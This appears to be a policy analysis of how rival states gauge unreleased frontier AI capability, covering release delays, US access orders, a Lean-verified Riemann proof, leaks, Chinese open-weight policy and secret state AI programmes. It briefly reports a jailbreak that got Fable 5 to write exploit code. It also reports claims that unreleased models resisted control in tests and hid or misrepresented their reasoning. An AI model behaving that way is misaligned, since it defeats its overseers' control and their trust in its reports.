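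In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Acharya and Delaney noted that OpenAI would not release the model for months.

A laboratory can also release a model while withholding some of its abilities. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company would at first limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, because the model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. Similarly, Anthropic's Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. A rival that buys the public version of such a model knows that the model exists and roughly how good it is, but may learn little about the ability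 it worries about most.

### From first evidence to general release

For three recent models, public evidence dates both their existence and their general release. OpenAI's olympiad model has only the first date.

| Model | Known to exist by | Who could use it then | General release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | OpenAI | No confirmed date | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Selected partners | 9 June 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | 63 days |
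| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | OpenAI staff, and soon vetted partners | 9 July 2026 | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | Vetted cyber defenders | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |

The first known use of GPT-5.6 was about 34 days before its broad release. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced on a forum for Lean users that he had used a new model called Sol to translate a difficult proof into Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Sol had worked on the project for three weeks, so it was in use by about 5 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) identifies Sol as the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released broadly on 9 July. Counting from 26 June instead would give an interval of 13 days.

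Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September in a post of the same name (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), and announced in a second post 13 days later that it was open to everyone. A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) says the release followed months of delays. The model may have been working inside Google for much of that time, or Google may have needed the time to make it good enough to release.

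The three known intervals average about 30 days, but this average is not a reliable measure of how far laboratories are ahead of their products. Each interval starts when outsiders first have evidence of a model, which may be long after the developer finished it, as the 218-day wait for GPT-4 shows. The average also leaves out models that developers never released, which have the longest intervals.

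The model that reaches the public may not be the one outsiders first heard about. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Google also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad, then sold a Deep Think model that it described as a "variation" of the winning one, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. In such cases the interval is the time until the public got a similar model, which could be better or worse than the original.

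A short delay before release can also hide a large lead in capability. Anthropic held back Mythos-class models for only 63 days, but Epoch AI's cyber index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking.

The lead also changes from week to week. Suppose a laboratory finishes a better model every 120 days and holds each one back for 60. The public then has the laboratory's best model half the time and is one model behind the rest of the time. A rival that knew both numbers would still need to know where the laboratory was in this cycle to work out the current lead.

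### How Washington changed the release dates

Developers' own caution explains the delay to Mythos. From June 2026 the US government also affected who could use new models, and when.

On 12 June, a US government order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to cut off all users of both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not give details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak.

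Researchers at Amazon had found the technique, using it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Many found the same flaws, and all of them, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the exploit code. If that is right, the order kept from foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time.

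The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 85 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The suspension accounted for 19 of those days and did not change the model's capability.

OpenAI had similar trouble with GPT-5.6. *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati) describes growing confusion in the industry over the government's wish to review models before release. On 1 July, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The general release came eight days later. An analyst who took the wait as a sign of technical problems would have been wrong.

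Release dates also differ between countries. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The EU got 11 percent of them later than the United States or not at all, and Britain 7 percent. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases it found to regulation, mostly of personal data. In the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model came late to either market, but companies gave several models only to selected organisations. GovAI now thinks American security concerns may be a greater barrier for Europeans than their own regulation. If allies face such barriers, a rival state should expect to wait at least as long.

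The American government may know a good deal about a new model before a rival does. Anthropic has promised to give designated government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and the safeguards before broad release. Because the promise is about testing before release, it is less clear what officials would see of a model that Anthropic meant to keep for itself.

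### What employees told Axios

Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

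The sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. But the models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, as AI leaders have long predicted they would.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed that much stronger models existed, and neither indicated how much stronger they were.

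The two dozen sources may amount to far fewer independent observations, because colleagues see the same internal results and discuss them with one another. Some of the people who described the debates worked outside the two companies, and readers cannot tell how many of the sources had used the models themselves. Employees worried about safety also have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. Employees who own shares might benefit if investors believed their employer had something extraordinary, and Anthropic had gone public only five days earlier.

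The phrase "far more powerful" is also vague. It could describe a model that completes somewhat longer tasks or one that does work no public model can do. A rival could reasonably treat the report as good evidence that the gap exists but weak evidence of its size. Mills also cites firmer evidence, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician produced with an unreleased research version of Claude.

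### A proof that anyone can check

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, reports that Levent Alpöge found the claimed solution with Claude late on Sunday 15 November. Anthropic was about to list its shares, and he asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about announcing the result. The announcement came on Friday 20 November, the day after the listing.

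Alpöge published no readable paper. He released about 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). He said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and that the true length was 60,000 pages.

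His joke did not matter to the proof, because a computer could check every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that such a check has to answer:

- Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks the steps?

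The groups that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, confirmed the proof the next day. A foreign ministry could also confirm it using only the published code and a proof-checker, without access to Claude or trust in Anthropic. A developer can inflate a benchmark score by choosing favourable tests, but a sound checker will reject a false proof whatever settings the developer chooses.

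The first of the four questions still needs human judgement. As a reader commented under John D. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), formal verification cannot establish whether the author wrote down the right statement. The Riemann proof carries little risk of this, because it proves a statement that was already in Mathlib. The Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, shows why the wording matters, because a headline could describe either of two different proofs as solving it. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster proved the stronger result, that they can break down without any outside force.

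#### Who did the thinking?

A valid proof could come from a person, a model or both. Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* article that describes months of repeated work in which Alpöge, an expert number theorist, guided Claude. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The two accounts are compatible, since an expert may be needed to choose the approach even if the model then goes further than he could. Mowshowitz (2026) asks in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* how much Alpöge mattered. It is implausible that people wrote the proof's seventeen million lines of code by hand, but the code would not show whether a person supplied a few crucial ideas.

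Credit for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is also disputed. Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is still correct, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI's model can invent a method itself.

#### How much computing did it take?

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, which is about 100 years of work for a single agent. Another comment under Cook's post puts the computing cost of translating the proof into Lean at around $1 million or $2 million, though a reader's comment is a poor source for such a figure.

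A finished proof shows none of this. With enough computing, an ordinary model might solve a problem that a much better model could solve with far less. Proofs therefore set a lower bound on what a laboratory can do with its people, chips and models together. That combination may be what matters to a rival worried about what the laboratory could achieve. The bound is less useful to a rival trying to work out how well the model would perform for an army with few mathematicians and a limited budget.

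#### How many attempts failed?

OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt, which suggests little human help on each. But the results alone don't show how often the system succeeds. To use two hypothetical totals, its success rate would be about 75 percent if the company had tried 500 problems and less than 1 percent if it had tried 50,000. Even the lower rate would be remarkable, but a government could not rely on a system with that rate to solve a particular problem.

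Anthropic disclosed more about an earlier attempt. In August 2026 Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but found a weaker result about the same mathematical function, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 unsuccessful ideas and had 60 other copies of itself vet its approaches, while the staff did little more than encourage it. The mathematician James Maynard said at the time that he saw no way for any of these approaches to deal with the hypothesis itself. He may well have been right about the methods, but an analyst who treated the August result as the limit of Anthropic's ability would have been badly wrong by November.

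#### Does mathematical ability carry over?

A rival's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is unlikely to cause a state to lose a war. But the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including improving AI. He adds that a week earlier, forecasters still expected the hypothesis to be resolved in 2035.

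His argument is fairly convincing for hacking. An attack either works or fails, so a model can practise on millions of examples, much as it can with proofs. The argument is less convincing for AI research. Some of that work is writing and speeding up code, which gives quick feedback, but testing an idea for a frontier model can take weeks and a large share of a laboratory's chips. The Riemann proof is good reason to suspect that Anthropic's unreleased model would also be unusually strong in other testable subjects, but a rival would need separate evidence for each one.

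### Incidents, leaks and internal measures

The damage that unreleased models cause can also reveal what they are capable of. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to these models, including the hack of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Such an incident can be better evidence of hacking ability than a score on a simulated network, because the target was real and nobody chose it to make the model look good. It still sets only a lower bound on that ability, and a low one if the target was poorly defended. The victim's logs would not normally identify the model, so outsiders usually need the developer's records to know that an unreleased system was responsible.

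Developers sometimes publish a practical result when they release a model to a limited group. When Google gave Argon to vetted defenders, it said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Other experts can confirm that such a flaw exists, but the flaw alone does not show how much help the model had or how many programs it searched before finding it.

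Staff and product leaks are faster and much less reliable. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes accounts on X that look for traces of unreleased models and features, including TestingCatalog, which has 73,000 followers. By 19 August, almost two weeks before OpenAI's announcement about Astra, people on X were discussing when the model would come out. Some tried to work out the date by numerology after an OpenAI employee posted about another product. An analyst could have learned from this that Astra was probably coming, but hardly anything about what it could do.

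Leaks about a company's plans can be more informative. Foxxe Labs reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in spring 2026 that the company had finished pre-training a model code-named Spud and expected it to be very strong. OpenAI was closing its video app, Sora, to free computing power for the launch. Outsiders could see the closure, which made the rest of the story more believable, though a company might also close an app because it was losing money.

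Google DeepMind keeps an internal index of its models' capability, and in October 2026 it reported that the index had been rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) therefore found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

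A rival could use an index like this to see whether a laboratory is speeding up, which no single released model can show. Outsiders can also test Argon, so they can compare Google's scale with their own at one point. They have to trust Google for the rest, including its choice of what to count.

Seven weeks after Argon's general release, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His interview gives a different impression from the October report, but the two do not necessarily conflict. AI may be doing more of the work while progress gets harder, so that the index keeps rising at its old rate. Google's research may also have sped up since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have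 been promoting his products. Index scores for the models that Google has built since Argon would help to show which explanation is right, but outsiders know least about those models.

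## Why do states and firms disclose capability, and when do they stop?

Google chose to publish its internal index and can stop at any time. The laws in California, New York and the EU require some safety disclosures but do not make any company release weights, sell a model or announce a proof. Most of what a rival can see therefore depends on what companies and governments gain from showing it. Those gains could change quickly in a crisis, when the rival would most need the evidence.

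### What developers gain and what they risk

A company that wants revenue has to let customers use its models. Customers also find faults the company's own testers missed. A strong release helps attract staff and investors, and Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese start-ups learned this from the attention DeepSeek got in January 2025.

Governments benefit as well. DeepSeek's release improved China's standing by showing that the country was not as far behind as foreigners, and probably many Chinese officials, had thought. Companies around the world have since built Alibaba's Qwen models into their work, and Webster suggests that this may lead them to think better of China and buy more from its cloud providers. Wide adoption can also turn a country's technology into a standard abroad, since a business that has written its software around one family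 of models has to spend money to switch.

Disclosure also has drawbacks. Competitors can distil a model they can use and copy the design of one they can download, and criminals can misuse either. In a war, an enemy that already knows about a capability is harder to surprise and may have prepared a defence.

Revealing a capability can also push a rival to build it too. *Exclusive-Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) cites two people familiar with official discussions who said the Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security firm 360, said publicly that China needed to develop its own Mythos.

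### When states reveal secret weapons

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines "clandestine capabilities," which work only as long as the enemy does not know about them. A method of disabling missiles through a software flaw, for example, may stop working once the enemy finds and fixes the flaw, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy learns of it. But a secret weapon cannot deter anyone, and an enemy may not believe a vague claim about it.

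Green and Long conclude that a state is more willing to reveal a secret capability if it has other ways of doing the same job and the enemy would be slow to counter the capability. In 1983, for example, the Reagan administration revealed intercepts of Soviet air-defence communications to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Green and Long (2017) explain in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that the intercepts were useful but hardly unique, and that the Soviet air-defence forces would probably have resisted the expensive changes needed to stop the eavesdropping. Washington allegedly had another programme, CANOPY WING, for disrupting Soviet command systems. It kept that programme secret because it had no substitute for it and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.

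Their main case is American tracking of Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles, which Long described on a podcast by the journal International Security (2021). In the 1960s, tracking gave the United States warning of major war that it could hardly get any other way. American officials thought the Soviets could soon make their submarines harder to find, so they kept the capability secret until a spy ring in the US Navy revealed it. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines close to home, where other forces could protect them.

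By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its tracking ability. This time American admirals talked about it openly, even to Congress, because they believed the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew about it. Long thinks this openness was fairly effective in shaping Soviet military competition, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the Soviet Union's other troubles in that decade.

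A rough formula, which is not Green and Long's own, makes the tradeoff easier to see. Revealing a capability pays if

G > w × c × V

where G is the political gain from revealing it, w is the probability of war, c is the probability that the enemy counters the capability before the war starts, and V is what the state would lose by fighting without it. A state with good substitutes has a low V, and a slow enemy means a low c. If V is 100, w is 5 percent and c is 80 percent, the expected loss is 4, so even a modest political gain would justify revealing the capability. The formula ignores the chance that revealing it would itself make war less likely.

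Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145* that a state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective but apparently fed them false information about the technology. Green and Long cite a 1988 CIA assessment that found no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth.

### Exploits, models and AI research systems

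An exploit (code that attacks a particular software flaw) is very hard to reveal safely. Long uses software flaws as his example of a weakness an enemy can fix quickly, by changing a few lines of code and sending out an update. A state that demonstrated its only way into a rival's power grid would probably lose that access.

A model that finds and exploits flaws is more like the tank, because even if a rival learns about the model and fixes the flaws it knows of, the model can look for others. The model is also unlikely to be unique for long, since open-weight models took only about seven months to reach roughly the level of Mythos Preview on simulated networks. A state therefore loses fairly little by revealing to a rival that it has such a model. It loses more by publishing the weights, because that gives the rival the capability itself.

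A firm can show that its model is capable without revealing how it works, as a state can with a stealth aircraft. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was strong evidence that the company had a very capable model, but it gave outsiders no access to that model.

Green and Long's account fits an AI research system less well, because such a system speeds up the development of better AI and does not depend on a weakness that a rival could fix. The rival could instead try to steal it, hurry its own research or sabotage the project, as in the MAIM scheme. Secrecy would make all of these harder, so a state that thought it had a large lead would have good reason to say nothing. Companies have other incentives, though, and Google DeepMind's chief talked openly in November about how much AI was helping to build its own successors.

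### Why Chinese companies give their models away

China's open-weight releases, mainly from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba, are the largest current source of direct evidence about a rival's AI. Releasing weights makes commercial sense for companies that are behind. Customers who want the best model will pay the leader for it, but a follower can offer a cheap model that customers can run and modify on their own machines. The follower also has fewer secrets that the leader would want to copy.

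Webster adds that Chinese companies are short of chips and find it hard to serve all their users while training the next model. When the weights are public, users can run the model on their own computers. These motives weaken as a company catches up with the leader or obtains more chips, so a rival should not assume that the releases will continue.

The Chinese government has sent mixed signals about openness. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping called on the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as an endorsement of open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for security and controllability, and because the phrase about openness dates from a 2017 plan, before large language models existed. He thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

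Ten days before the speech, Potkin had reported that the Ministry of Commerce was talking with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Two of her sources said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. One source said officials also discussed making any leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

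In May, a group of Chinese legal experts suggested how such limits might work. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file paperwork, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or be available only within China. Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought regulations might soon change.

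The releases continued anyway. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Alibaba and Z.ai, which had both attended the ministry's meetings, published Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 in August.

Webster thinks fear of hacking is more likely to change Beijing's mind than fear of dissent. The state already watches Chinese online platforms closely, and the hardware for running the best models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars, so dissidents would gain little from downloading them. Hacking is a more serious worry because anyone could use a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets. Chinese models were still well behind at hacking when Webster wrote in August, but by November Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

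### Signs of closure

Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. The article says Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks.

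Z.ai can enforce the screening and monitoring only on its own service, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model not to refuse, so the delay gave little lasting protection against misuse. KIberblick reports that Z.ai did not release the weights under the permissive MIT licence, which may matter to a business but would be unlikely to stop an intelligence service.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without publishing its weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The company promised to publish only smaller Qwen4 models, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first Max model with public weights, according to the same post. Alibaba had kept earlier Max models such as Qwen3-Max closed, so withholding Qwen4-Max's weights looks more like a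 return to its usual practice than a new policy.

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came first on four of the 16 benchmarks in the announcement, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 beat it on the other 12. These scores do not suggest that Alibaba was hiding a breakthrough.

A commercial motive seems more likely. The new model uses 71 billion parameters for each token, down from 95 billion in Qwen3.8-Max, and Alibaba says the average cost of a task on its internal Work360 test fell from $4.43 to $1.67. If the weights were public, other cloud companies could use the same savings to undercut Alibaba. Government pressure is also possible, but Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max after attending the ministry's meetings, so the meetings alone are a poor explanation.

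Outsiders still lose some evidence when Qwen4-Max's weights are closed. Alibaba says it removed training data aimed at boosting attack skills. Customers can use the API to test how well the model attacks software, but they cannot fine-tune the weights to remove its refusals and see how much ability remains.

China has restricted AI experts' travel more tightly than the release of model weights. Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* reported in September that founders of promising start-ups, leading researchers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and senior managers needed Beijing's permission to go abroad, even for short private trips, and that the rule had just been extended to their spouses and children. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) describes separate rules, in force since 15 September, that allow exit bans on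 people suspected of breaking export controls or technology trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security.

Potkin also notes that in April China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. A researcher who moves abroad can tell a rival about training methods, failed experiments and unreleased models, which the rival can't learn from model weights. Beijing seems to be guarding that knowledge while still letting companies give away finished models.

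### Reasons to mislead

Companies that want customers or investors tend to overstate what their models can do. Alibaba said Qwen4-Max beat Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks. Stan reports that Alibaba's own charts showed mixed results. The model led Opus 5.5 by 75.7 to 74.2 on one coding test but trailed Kimi K3.1 by 48.5 to 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A company that fears restrictions may understate a dangerous ability, and Washington's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave American companies a reason to do so.

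A state that is preparing a surprise has good reason to understate its capability. A sudden silence would attract attention, so it could let its companies release good models as usual and keep a better one for itself. Holmes notes that complete secrecy has a drawback, because a weapon may perform poorly if its users never practise under realistic conditions. A government could test a secret model on simulated networks, but it would miss many of the faults that millions of customers would find.

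States sometimes exaggerate as well. Mahnken observes in *Selective Disclosure* that revealing part of a capability can provoke a rival into spending money on defences against something it only half understands. Appearances can also mislead without any false claim. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships looked formidable with their missiles and guns on deck, while superior American ships kept their missiles out of sight inside the hull. When a company boasts about a technology and its government plays it down, an analyst should not assume the truth lies halfway between, since both may be misleading and the government may be describing a different model.

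### Would disclosure survive a crisis?

*Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, uses a formal model of two rival states to work out when a state benefits from revealing a secret weapon in a crisis. It might do so as a substitute for direct military pressure, to restrain a risk-taking opponent, or to make up for setbacks in another war. In each case the aim is to make the opponent less confident of winning. A government that feared an attack might therefore want its rival to see some of its best AI.

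Long is more doubtful because an opponent that backs down while the dispute remains unsettled can fix the weaknesses it has just learned about and return in two years. He sees more value in revealing capabilities during prolonged peacetime competition, when a state can secure lasting political gains. Jensen and colleagues also mention the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who saw little use in revealing new weapons in peacetime because they are most effective in war.

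The disagreement depends largely on how fast the opponent can respond. In the earlier example, raising the probability of war from 5 to 50 percent raises the expected loss from 4 to 40. But if the opponent needs two years to respond and the crisis lasts two months, c might fall from 80 to 5 percent, which would reduce the expected loss to 2.5. A state in a crisis would therefore have strong reason to hide exploits, which an opponent can patch quickly, but might well demonstrate a powerful model.

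Ordinary commercial releases would be less likely to continue. Washington cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 without a military crisis, and Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Both governments would have reasons to hesitate. Their companies would lose revenue, foreign customers would look for other suppliers, and a sudden stop might convince the other side that an attack was coming. Those reasons might well be enough to keep releases going in a long dispute over trade or chips, but they would probably matter little if either government expected a war.

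A rival would then have to rely on whatever the other government chose to demonstrate and on the weights it had already downloaded, which would soon be out of date. At the rate of progress Epoch AI measured on its capabilities index, six months without releases would leave the rival's evidence roughly 7 points behind, nearly as much as the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

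## Could a state develop and use its decisive AI systems in secret?

Ending public releases would hide what a country's companies build next, but not the companies themselves, their staff or their data centres. A government that wanted a decisive system, one that would change the balance between rival states, might try to hide more than that. It has four broad options:

- have a known company keep its best model off the market
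- adapt a public model in secret for military or intelligence work
- take over a company's research and run it as a state project
- build a programme that nobody outside knows exists

The options need very different amounts of computing power, staff, data and security.

### Keeping a company's best model off the market

A company needs almost no additional resources to withhold a model, since it has trained the model with its own chips, people and data. Laboratories already hold models back for weeks or months for their own reasons, so a rival can infer little from a delay alone.

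The difficult part is guarding the weights. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes five security levels that researchers at RAND, an American think tank, drew up for AI models. The highest is meant to stop the best intelligence services, which may assign 1,000 or more people to hacking, recruiting insiders and tampering with hardware. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said that nobody has a reliable way to stop outsiders from extracting the weights of an AI system connected to the internet. A state that wanted to be safe from theft would therefore have to limit how it used the model, and would get less out of it.

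Nevo also pointed out that most people in a laboratory don't need direct access to the full model's weights, so the strictest rules would cover only small groups. That makes theft easier to prevent. But colleagues who can't copy a model may still know how good it is and talk about it, as the leaks to Axios from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest. A government could probably hide the details of a withheld model for some months, but it should not count on hiding that the model exists.

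The advantage from a secret AI system may not last much longer than the secrecy. Open-weight models took about seven months to roughly match Mythos Preview's performance on simulated networks, and a company that withholds a model earns no sales revenue from it in the meantime.

### Adapting a public model

A state that starts from downloaded weights skips pre-training, usually the largest single training run, but still needs compute for post-training. Moonshot's reinforcement learning for Kimi K3 may have taken between 4.3 × 10²⁴ and 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A military data centre of that size could therefore do most of that training in 100 days even on the higher estimate, although reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently and might take twice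 as long.

A secret state project could draw on data that no company has, such as intercepted messages and records of past cyber operations. It would have no customers, and it could run on the classified networks that armed forces already maintain. A few dozen specialists might be enough, though good ones are scarce.

Advertisements for suppliers show that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are adapting public models. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) counted a dozen PLA tenders that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found requests in three years of PLA documents to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others.

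Some of the notices include the models' intended uses. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports on a study by two committees of the US House of Representatives. A 10 July notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range and listed support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" as requirements. In October 2024 the PLA sought Z.ai's GLM models for an office network where staff could adapt them for local use. In January 2026 it sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The committees also reported, with moderate confidence, that visits to Z.ai's headquarters by people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit pointed to a channel between the unit and the company. They did not learn what the visitors discussed.

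Chinese researchers also publish some of this work. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

A tender shows what a buyer wanted, but not whether the supplier delivered it or whether it worked. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Some Chinese officers also seem unconvinced by the technology. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes a continuing debate about it alongside ambitions to build it into the whole chain of command and surveillance.

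CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* calls the PLA's public notices "strikingly explicit" about sensitive capabilities. They include requests for technology to detect American naval forces on and under the sea and to counter American space systems. The PLA has to tell its many potential suppliers what it wants. CSET found that 1,560 organisations won at least one of 2,857 AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the 15 most successful were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The PLA presumably places its most secret orders with such long-standing partners and doesn't advertise them, so the notices may give a better picture of its routine work than of its best work.

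A rival can therefore learn that the PLA is adapting particular models, and can download and test the originals. But it can't test the adapted versions, which could be much more capable, as GLM-5.3 was after more post-training. Of the four options, adapting released models gives a state the most capability in secret for the least money.

### Taking over a company's work

A government that took control of a leading laboratory would get a large amount of computing power at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that, at the end of 2025, five American developers were each using computing power equivalent to between 615,000 (SpaceXAI) and 1.74 million (OpenAI) H100 chips.

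OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 to serve about a billion people. Those people would notice the same day if the US government took over all of that computing power, but they might notice nothing if it took over 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 6 percent. Satellite images would not help much in detecting the smaller diversion. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data centre can leave open who uses it and how much.

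A state could also use AI chips that belong to owners other than the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Monitoring only the best-known laboratories would therefore miss most of the world's AI chips.

Staff would be a bigger obstacle than chips, at least in the United States. AI Frontiers reports that a standard government background check can take months or years, and that by some measures nearly half of the best AI researchers are originally from China. Many of them might never get clearance. Others would refuse to live under wartime rules when private companies wanted to hire them. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, predicted that engineers sent to rural North Dakota would leave for a start-up. Beijing has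 more control over its researchers, many of whom already need permission to go abroad.

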